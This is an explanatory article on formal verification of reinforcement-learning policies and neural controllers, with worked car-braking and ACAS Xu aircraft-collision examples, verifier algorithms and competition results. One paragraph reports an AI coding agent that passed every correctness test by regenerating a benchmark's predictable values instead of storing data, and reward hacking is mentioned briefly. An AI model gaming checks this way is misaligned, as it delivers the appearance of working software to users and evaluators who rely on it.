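# Formal verification of reinforcement learning policies against stakeholder requirements

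## What it means to prove a requirement about a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn more. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to an action. The system may be a car, an aircraft or a power grid.

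Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property. Engineers have used it for years on hardware and on software such as operating-system kernels. To verify a policy, they write down a property that stakeholders (the people responsible for the system or affected by it) want, for instance that a car never hits the vehicle ahead. They then try to prove that the policy has this property in every situation the proof covers, including those nobody has tried.

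*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) names autonomous vehicles, power systems and robots as fields that require strict adherence to stakeholder requirements, and where the difficulty of verifying policies blocks deployment. Verification is difficult partly because training typically yields only the policy and an estimate of the reward it will collect, which give an engineer little to analyse. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still lists the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to deployment.

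### A car approaching a stopped vehicle

Suppose a car is driving towards a stopped vehicle in its lane. For now, the gap d in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second are enough to describe the situation. Once a second, the policy reads both numbers and either coasts or brakes.

The usual model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S (here the pairs of d and v), a set of actions A (coast, brake), a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and actions that results when the policy acts in this process.

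Suppose the car starts 60 metres from a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second, and its brakes reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second. If the policy coasts for one second and then brakes, the states (distance, speed) at one-second intervals are (60, 20), (40, 20), (24, 12) and (16, 4), and the car stops 15 metres short. If it coasts for two seconds, the car reaches (20, 20). Stopping from that speed takes v²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, so the car hits the stopped vehicle about 1.4 seconds later even under full braking. The car has not yet collided at (20, 20), but no available action can prevent a collision. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that this is why blocking the last bad action is not enough, since the action that caused the crash may have come many steps earlier.

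### Why reward and clean test runs fall short

Training maximises the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards averaged over trajectories, so a policy can score well despite rare disasters. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points and a collision loses 10,000. A policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips averages about 99.9 points, so it outranks a policy that never crashes but drives a little more slowly and averages 99.5. A larger penalty gives crashes more weight, but a high average still doesn't guarantee that a policy never crashes.

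Training a policy with a reward aimed at safety does not prove that the policy is safe. In the experiments of *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020), a neural-network controller learned from a cost function designed to avoid collisions, but the analysis found starting states from which it was unsafe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points to a further problem, reward hacking, in which a policy collects a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted.

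Testing works for common failures, but rare ones can take a very large number of runs to detect. If a policy fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.003 and n = 1,000, that is about 5 percent, so a thousand runs without a failure rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above roughly three in a thousand. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that it takes at least 1/ε runs to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. A carmaker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of good driving would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles.

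In simulation, a typical trained humanoid, whose task was to stay standing, fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester choosing starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training had used, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall. Uesato and colleagues instead used earlier, weaker versions of the policy to learn which starting positions were dangerous, and in the median case their search found a fall within 33 episodes. This kind of search, called falsification, can prove that a policy violates a requirement, but failing to find a violation does not prove that the policy meets the requirement.

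The same controller's observed safety and proved safety can differ widely. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) compares controllers on a lane-following task. Every rival controller had an observed safety record above 99.9 percent over 500-step episodes. The paper's own controller had a perfect record, but the proof of its safety covered only 80 steps. In a simulation by Kresse and colleagues, a car steered past obstacles with no unsafe runs in 1,000, but their verifier reported a possible violation three time steps after the start.

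### The claim that every proof makes

However a proof works inside, it concerns three things: a policy P, a specification R and an environment model M. The specification is the requirement in a formal language, so that a program can check it. The environment model is the mathematical description of the physical system and its surroundings. The claim is always that P satisfies R on every execution M allows or, in symbols,

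for every trajectory τ that P and M can produce together, τ ⊨ R,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". One trajectory that breaks R is enough to refute the claim. Such a trajectory is a counterexample.

M includes the laws of motion, the starting states, the strength of the brakes, the error in the sensors and what other road users may do. In the car example, M must exclude a start at (20, 20), since no policy could meet the requirement from there. Kresse and colleagues explicitly restricted the starting states in a car-following task where the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. They started only from states in which braking can still prevent a collision, and covered about 96 percent of that region up to a chosen distance. After repair, all five of their learned controllers were proved to meet the requirement for unlimited time. The proofs do not cover the remaining 4 percent of the region or a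 lead vehicle that brakes.

### From an intention to a formula

Stakeholder intent is what the people concerned want, whether or not they have written it down. For the car, the passengers want to arrive unhurt and reasonably soon, the people in the stopped vehicle want not to be hit, and the driver behind wants some warning before the car brakes. A safety engineer writes part of this down as the stakeholder requirement "The car shall not hit the vehicle ahead," which leaves out the warning that the driver behind wants.

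Turning the sentence into a specification requires a language that can express order in time. The most common is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced for this purpose in 1977. Its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of states. They combine statements about single states, such as d > 0, using "not", "and", "or", "implies" and a few operators for time.

| Operator | Written | Holds at a given step if | For the car |
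|---|---|---|---|
| always | □p | p is true now and at every later step | □(d > 0): the gap never closes |
| eventually | ◇p | p is true now or at some later step | ◇(arrived): the car reaches its destination |
| until | p 𝒰 q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | (v ≤ 5) 𝒰 passed: the car stays slow until it has passed the stopped vehicle |

There is also "next", written ○p, for the step immediately after the present one.

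The requirement becomes □(d > 0). The engineer has made several decisions in writing it this way. Because d measures the gap along the lane, the formula covers rear-end collisions but ignores a scrape along the side. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define "no collision" more broadly, requiring that the ground area the car occupies never overlap that of any other vehicle or obstacle. The time step also matters, because a formula that applies once a second leaves out whatever happens in between. Kresse and colleagues therefore also check the states that the car passes through between two decisions.

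A parked car satisfies □(d > 0). The engineer can exclude that solution by adding a goal, which gives □(d > 0) ∧ ◇(arrived), where ∧ means "and". The first half is a safety property (nothing bad ever happens) and the second is a liveness property (something good eventually happens). But ◇ ("eventually") sets no deadline, so a car that takes a year to arrive still satisfies the formula. Signal temporal logic, an extension that Manganaris and colleagues describe, attaches time intervals to the operators and works directly on measured quantities such as speed. It can express the requirement that the car start braking within half a second whenever the gap falls below 40 metres.

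### Three gaps, of which a proof closes one

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) names the places where a system can pass its checks and still disappoint. The paper is about software produced by AI coding agents, so P is a program. R covers any recorded requirement, formal or not. The scheme applies unchanged to a policy because it depends only on the roles of P, R and M and on an evaluator that accepts or rejects P.

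The requirement gap is the difference between stakeholder intent and the stated requirements. It can arise because a requirement leaves something out, allows two readings, conflicts with another requirement or goes out of date. A policy that brakes hard at every shadow satisfies □(d > 0) but endangers the driver behind, whom the requirement omits. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example of conflicting requirements from two Singapore driving handbooks. One advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids crossing a double white line. On a narrow road with a badly parked car, a driver cannot follow both rules.

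The model gap is the difference between the environment model and the world in which the policy runs. The calculation above assumed that the brakes slow the car at 8 metres per second squared. On a slippery road where they deliver only 4, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres, so the car that starts braking at 40 metres crashes instead of stopping with 15 metres to spare. The proof is still correct for the environment model, but the model assumed stronger braking than this road allows.

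The evaluation gap occurs when the evaluator accepts P even though P violates R on some execution that M allows. This usually happens because the tests omit the bad case, such as a starting speed nobody tried.

A case that Krentsel and colleagues discuss shows how the first two gaps can combine. An AI agent had to speed up a program that stores and returns data. Its version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did so by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing the data. The requirements did not include keeping whatever a user supplies (requirement gap), and real users' data, unlike the benchmark's, are not predictable (model gap).

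For a fixed R and M, a sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every execution rather than a sample. The proof system must be sound, and the software that checks the proof must be correct. Rounding in computer arithmetic can violate these conditions when verifying neural networks, so Kresse and colleagues had to bound or rule out rounding errors throughout their verifier for its verdicts to be valid.

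A proof, however good, does not close the other two gaps. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify them closed in an open, changing world, because intent is partly unspoken and shifts as people see a system at work, and because no reasoning inside M can reveal what M leaves out. An engineer can add wet roads to the model, but the same question then arises about ice. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it has a stated limit. Both gaps can close for an 8-bit adder that only has to produce the right sum for every pair of inputs, because intent and world are small enough to write down in full. That is far from true of a public road, though a fenced test track with one vehicle comes somewhat closer.

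Engineers have an older pair of words for part of this division. Verification checks that a system meets its specification; validation checks that the specification is what the stakeholders wanted. Suppose the distance sensor sits two metres behind the car's front bumper, and someone writes □(d > 0) with d as the sensor reading. A policy can pass verification and still push its bumper two metres into the vehicle ahead. Only a person who compares the formula with its purpose will catch the mistake. (Some engineers also speak of validating a model, by which they mean comparing M with measurements. That work bears on the model gap.)

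### How guarantees differ

Two proofs about the same policy can support very different conclusions. Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods for trained policies by three main criteria, the first of which is how much of the policy's behaviour a proof covers.

Step-wise verification checks a single decision. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, then checks whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. For the car, the region might be all gaps below 40 metres at speeds between 18 and 22 metres per second, with "accelerate" as the forbidden output. This proof needs no model of how the car moves, so M is only the input region. Closed-loop verification, which the survey calls multi-step, checks whole trajectories. For the car, it means proving that no allowed starting state ever leads to a collision. M has to include the car's motion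 because the policy and the environment model affect each other.

Proving that a policy meets a requirement at each step does not prove that it is safe over a whole run. A policy that always coasts passes a step-wise check against accelerating within 40 metres of a stopped vehicle, but it still drives into the vehicle. Marzari and colleagues likewise point out that a policy can be robust to sensor noise at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as small errors add up.

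The survey also distinguishes formal guarantees, which hold for every case M allows, from probabilistic ones, which bound the chance of a violation or hold with a stated confidence.

The third concerns the verifier. A sound verifier never calls an unsafe system safe, and a complete one always reaches a verdict. Many tools give up completeness for speed by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some that it cannot. If this set includes no collision, the system is safe. If it does include one, the system may or may not be able to reach it. For the simulated car with 1,000 clean runs, Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the violation their verifier reported was a rare behaviour that sampling had missed or a product of the approximation. The controller passed after they changed its action in 39 small regions of its input space.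 A failed proof is thus weaker evidence of danger than a counterexample that someone can replay.

The strongest combination is not always achievable. Even the step-wise question is NP-hard for common types of network, and the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the network's size in the worst case. For closed loops that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, exact reachability is in general undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. The available tools reflect these limits. In Marzari and colleagues' table comparing methods, only three entries reason about whole trajectories, and two of them give probabilistic guarantees.

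## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about single advisories

Every large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns of an impending mid-air collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing a newer family of systems, ACAS X, whose version for unmanned aircraft is ACAS Xu. Once a second, ACAS Xu compares the aircraft it protects (the ownship) with a nearby one (the intruder) and outputs one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the ownship can keep its course. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The designers wanted fewer collisions and as few unnecessary alerts as possible.

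The advisories originally came from a table that was computed without trial-and-error learning. The designers modelled encounters as a partially observable Markov decision process, an MDP whose state the system observes only through imperfect sensors. They solved it by dynamic programming, which works backwards through a known model to compute how good each action is in each state. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Engineers therefore used supervised learning to train neural networks to imitate the table, with its entries as the correct answers. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

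Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance ρ and direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system uses nine values of τ and five possible previous advisories, with a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 neurons and gives each advisory a score. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

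ACAS Xu is not strictly a case of reinforcement learning, but it became the standard test for policy verification because a verifier analyzes the finished network, regardless of how it was trained. The networks are also small, and their inputs have a clear physical meaning, so people can say what the right advisory would be. Marzari and colleagues include ACAS Xu among their benchmarks for reinforcement learning policies.

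### Requirements as ranges of inputs

Earlier collision-avoidance logic was tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many runs leave gaps between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties that the networks should have at every point of a specified region. Three of them are below, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians.

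| Property | In words | Input region | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well | ρ ≥ 55,947.7; own speed ≥ 1,145; intruder's speed ≤ 60 | score of "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network gives an alert | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; own speed ≥ 980; intruder's speed ≥ 960 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
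| 8 | With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network keeps that advisory or clears the conflict | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score |

The head-on property (number 3) establishes that the network gives an alert, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft avoid a collision. At the speeds in the table, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in under a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) counts any approach within 500 feet as a collision, and by that measure no advisory can prevent one if the aircraft are at the same altitude. Whether they collide depends on all the earlier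 advisories, so it is a question for closed-loop verification.

The region also fills only about one part in 40 million of the volume spanned by the full ranges of the five inputs, though real encounters are not spread evenly over that volume. Writing more properties helps only partly. Clavière and colleagues argue that engineers usually cannot write a complete specification for such a network, because the only full description of what it should do is a set of examples.

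### Searching for a counterexample

Let f be the network in a step-wise check, X the region of inputs and Y the set of forbidden outputs. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. Any such x is a counterexample, and if a sound solver shows that there is none, the property holds for every input in X. For the head-on property, X is the box in the table, and Y contains every output in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

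Most of a network is easy for such a solver. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and a standard method, the simplex algorithm, handles large systems of linear equations and inequalities. The difficulty is the nonlinear function that the neuron then applies to this sum, which in ACAS Xu is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive values unchanged (the neuron is active) and turns negative ones into 0 (the neuron is inactive). The problem becomes linear once the solver fixes every neuron as active or inactive, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

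A network with one input and two neurons is enough to see how this works. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h₁ − h₂.

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6, so the solver searches for an x that gives y > 0.6. Since x is never negative, the first neuron is always active and h₁ = x. The second neuron can be in either state, so the solver splits the problem into two cases:

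- If it is inactive, then x ≤ 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If it is active, then x ≥ 0.5 and h₂ = x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Neither case allows y > 0.6, which proves the property.

Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method so that it needs few of these splits. It treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. It then corrects one of the two, and it splits on a neuron only after correcting it five times. It also keeps tightening the range of values that each variable can take. If these ranges show that a neuron's input is always positive or always negative, that neuron needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons, the rest needed no split.

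This was a large step in 2017, when dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex was tested against five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. It answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers answered three.

The ten properties were harder to prove. Reluplex proved the first one for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about 110 hours in total, and ran out of time on the other four. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks tested. It also ran out of time on property 7, which covers the entire range of all five inputs and forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large.

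Two of the failures show that a counterexample can expose a fault in either the network or the requirement. For property 8, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks were behaving acceptably, but the property didn't allow for their strong preference for repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. In both cases, it took people who knew the system to determine whether the network or the requirement was at fault.

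Katz and colleagues also proved that step-wise verification is NP-hard, by showing that a ReLU network can encode a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three terms in a clause is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for all n clauses and add up the results. An input that makes the total equal n solves the puzzle, so a fast verifier for every ReLU network would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT. This does not mean that every network is hard to verify, and the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be well within reach.

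### Bounding the output

A verifier can also over-approximate the set of outputs that the network can produce from X, instead of searching for a bad input. The simplest method propagates intervals through the network one layer at a time. In the small example, x in [0, 1] gives h₁ in [0, 1]. The second neuron receives x − 0.5, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so h₂ is in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the interval for h₂ from the interval for h₁ puts y in [−0.5, 1].

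That range includes values above 0.6, so it does not prove the property. It does not refute the property either. An output of 1, for example, is impossible because it would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so x would have to be both 1 and at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic includes this output because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same x.

Because the computed set over-approximates the network's possible outputs, the property holds if the set contains no forbidden outputs. An overlap is inconclusive, since the network may never produce the forbidden outputs in the set. To show a violation, a verifier normally has to find an actual input and run the network on it to confirm that the output is forbidden.

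Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. On the lower half, where x is in [0, 0.5], the second neuron outputs 0 and y is in [0, 0.5], so the property holds. On the upper half, h₁ is in [0.5, 1] and h₂ is in [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic gives y in [0, 1] and the proof attempt fails again. Tracking the linear dependence on x solves this problem. Both neurons are active on the upper half, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 and the property holds there too.

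Plain intervals would also work if the input were split into small enough pieces. On a piece of the upper half with width w, they give an upper bound of 0.5 + w, so five pieces of width 0.1 are enough. But a network with five inputs, each cut into five pieces, has 3,125 boxes to check. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so tracking the dependence is usually the better choice.

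Linear relaxation does this even when a neuron can be in either state. It encloses the bent ReLU function between two straight lines. On the full range of x, the second neuron's output lies below the line 0.5x and above the line s(x − 0.5), for any slope s from 0 to 1. Since y = x − h₂, the lower line gives an upper bound on y:

y ≤ x − s(x − 0.5).

With s = 0, this gives only y ≤ 1, which is no better than intervals. With s = 1, it gives y ≤ 0.5 for every x, which proves the property without splitting. A poor choice of line can make a true property look unprovable. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks.

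In a real network, the slack between the lines builds up over hundreds of neurons, so one pass is often not enough. Branch and bound combines bounding with splitting. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the problem, either by dividing the input region or by fixing an undecided neuron as active in one branch and inactive in the other. It discards each branch that the new bounds prove safe and keeps splitting the rest, while also searching for a real counterexample. When every neuron in a branch has a fixed state, the branch is a linear problem that a solver can solve exactly. Good bounds remove whole branches early, but the number of branches can still grow exponentially.

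### What current tools can settle

The VNN-COMP competition has compared such tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The ACAS Xu part has 186 instances, which cover the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance.

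Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The instances include property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. All three tools ran on machines with graphics processors, so some of the progress since 2017 may be due to hardware. A deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much the refinements matter. It looks for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds without branching, and settled 49.5 percent of the instances.

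Not all of the 47 counterexamples are defects. Most of the networks violate property 2, which was too strict. The competition also applies properties 3 and 4 to three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those three are for aircraft that will keep their vertical separation for at least another minute and whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", so repeating that advisory may well be right.

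The best tools now perform about equally well on ACAS Xu, but they still differ on larger networks. α,β-CROWN won the competition by settling 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. On 60 instances about image classifiers, chosen to include some it had previously failed to settle, it settled 38, and no other tool settled more. Vibecheck came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

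Good results on ACAS Xu may not carry over to policies trained with reinforcement learning. In a survey by Marzari and colleagues, many tools took similar amounts of time on property 1 of ACAS Xu, but their times differed more on policies trained for small control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. On those policies, tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. The comparison covers only single decisions under sensor noise, and Marzari and colleagues note that no standard benchmark exists for whole trajectories.

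### Mapping safe and unsafe inputs

Unsafe-region enumeration computes the whole set of inputs in X that lead to forbidden outputs, so it shows how widespread a problem is, while a single counterexample shows only that the problem exists. An engineer can use this set to collect more training data where the policy fails, to estimate how large the danger is, or to decide where a backup should take over.

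Exact maps take a lot of computation because the task is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem. Marzari and colleagues report figures for VCAS, a related system that issues vertical advisories.

| Method | Share of unsafe region found | Approximation error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP (bounds) | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
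| ε-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

PREMAP was about 500 times as fast as the exact method and missed a little over 9 percent of the unsafe region. That is an excellent tradeoff for retraining, but inputs outside the map can't all be assumed safe, because they include the part PREMAP missed. Proving that every input outside a map is safe requires a map that contains all the unsafe inputs, along with some safe ones. Methods for producing such maps exist, but according to the survey they scale poorly to large policies.

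In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) looked for safe regions instead. From about 2.7 million ACAS Xu inputs with known advisories, they grouped neighbouring inputs that shared the same advisory. They reasoned that a network is probably consistent where its examples are dense, then used Reluplex to check every point in each group's region, including those between the examples.

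This gave proofs for 177 regions. In 125 of them, the network always outputs the expected advisory. In the other 52, the proof rules out only particular wrong advisories. One of the 125 is centred on (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), with the five inputs rescaled. The advisory is "clear of conflict" whenever the absolute differences from these values add up to no more than 0.28. The search also found inputs for which a network advised "strong right" when it should have advised "clear of conflict", and the system's developers confirmed the error.

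Păsăreanu and colleagues stress that such guarantees hold only inside the regions. The aircraft therefore needs a monitor that detects inputs outside them and switches to a fail-safe action. Safety then depends on the monitor and the fail-safe action as well as on the proof.

### Whether the verdict holds on the aircraft

Verifiers can contain bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, while most came from a single tool, whose developer traced them to a last-minute bug in its output.

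Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, which can be checked by running the network on them. An error in a proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a violation. The competition therefore includes problems with answers known in advance. One set consists of networks built from 3-SAT problems, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Another contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods tend to miss them.

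Rounding is a subtler source of error, since many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers. Reluplex could have used exact fractions, but exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations from the originals if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

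The network on the aircraft also rounds, possibly differently from the verifier, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Such differences complicated the competition's rules. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the rules could count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly. The organisers run it through one fixed version of the software, and it counts as a refutation only if the output violates the property with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts are now reproducible but still depend on that one implementation.

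How much rounding error matters depends on the property's margin. In the small example, y never exceeds 0.5, so the property y ≤ 0.6 still holds if the deployed program's error is below 0.1. The property y ≤ 0.5 is also true in exact arithmetic, but it has no margin, so the slightest upward error would break it. In ACAS Xu, if two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding could change which one is lowest. An engineer can guard against this by proving a stricter property, for instance that the score of "clear of conflict" exceeds the lowest score by more than the largest possible rounding error.

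If engineers store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, the aircraft runs a different function from the one in the proof, and the guarantee carries over only if the margin covers the difference. If they retrain the network to correct a fault, such as the violation of property 8 that Reluplex found, no earlier proof applies to the new network, and they have to run them all again.

Verifiers can also account for rounding themselves. PyRAT's developers state that it does so on ordinary processors, but they do not extend the claim to graphics processors. In the longer term, the competition's organisers want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, so that engineers would have to trust only the checker instead of the verifier.

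## Aircraft collision avoidance: whether the aircraft collide

Pilots, operators and regulators want aircraft not to collide, and they measure this by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reports that fewer than one in ten of these events is an actual collision. Regulators judge a system by its risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Pilots also want few unnecessary alerts and few reversals (being told to climb and then to descend), because both make them trust the system less.

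A risk ratio is an average over many simulated encounters. A proof has to cover every encounter that the environment model allows. For a system that gives turn advisories, such as ACAS Xu, the specification is

□ ¬(ρ < 500 ∧ τ = 0),

where ¬ means "not", ρ is the horizontal distance in feet and τ = 0 means that the aircraft are at the same altitude.

A policy can satisfy properties of single advisories and still violate this formula. For example, the head-on property only requires an alert, so a policy that alternated every second between "strong left" and "strong right" would satisfy it, but the ownship would fly almost straight at the intruder.

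No policy can satisfy the formula against every intruder, because a faster aircraft that steers towards the ownship will eventually reach it. The environment model therefore has to limit what the intruder can do.

### Working backwards from a near collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the formula for the 45 ACAS Xu networks at every speed the networks were trained for, which is 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder.

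The environment model makes the system's task easier than it is in practice. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the ownship flies straight too. A real system must handle sensor noise, slow pilots and turning intruders, but it should at least be safe without them. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, and the analysis checks for a near collision once a second.

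The method starts from the near collisions and works backwards:

1. **Round the state.** Before each decision, the system rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, at first with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can simply run it on each one and never has to reason about its neurons.
2. **Divide up the unsafe states.** Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. Four squares cover the 500-foot circle around it. There are 11 speed bands for the ownship, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 possible last advisories and 2 cases for altitude (already level with each other, or converging). Multiplied together, these give 1,267,200 pieces.
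3. **Go back one second.** For a known turn rate, the state one second earlier is a linear function of the present state. The verifier can therefore compute the exact set of predecessors of each piece, without over-approximating.
4. **Discard predecessors that the network rules out.** If a piece assumes that the last advisory was "weak right", the verifier runs the network on every grid cell that the predecessor set touches. It drops the cells where the network gives any other advisory. Which network is in use depends on the advisory before that one, so the verifier tries all five possibilities.
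5. **Repeat.** If no predecessors remain, no encounter can end in that piece. If some lie more than 60,760 feet apart, the rounded system has an encounter that ends in a near collision.

If every piece runs out of predecessors, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, Bak and Tran take a starting state from the unsafe encounter and simulate the original networks from there, without rounding. If the aircraft still come too close, the simulation is a real counterexample. If they don't, the grid was too coarse, and the search starts again with one of the steps halved. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually produces either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a counterexample in the original one.

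A proof for the rounded system does not apply to the original, which may give different advisories in two states that round to the same values. The proof would apply to an aircraft only if the aircraft rounded its inputs in the same way.

### Near collisions in the original networks

The first, coarse grid was enough to disprove safety. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in these encounters. Bak and Tran describe four counterexamples, two of them from later searches over narrower speed ranges.

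| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship starts turning right as soon as the intruder is in range, but it is too slow. They come within 309 feet. |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back. They come within 254 feet. |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft start 75 seconds from losing vertical separation. The ownship keeps turning right and is 499 feet away when they reach the same altitude. |
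| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advisory flips from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the near collision. |

In the second encounter, the system causes the danger. Given the starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. A system with a good risk ratio can still create danger in this way, because the encounters it makes safe outweigh the few it makes dangerous.

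The fourth likely comes from how the network receives the intruder's direction. The advisory flips just as the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship and the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The aircraft have hardly moved, but one of the network's inputs has gone from one end of its range to the other.

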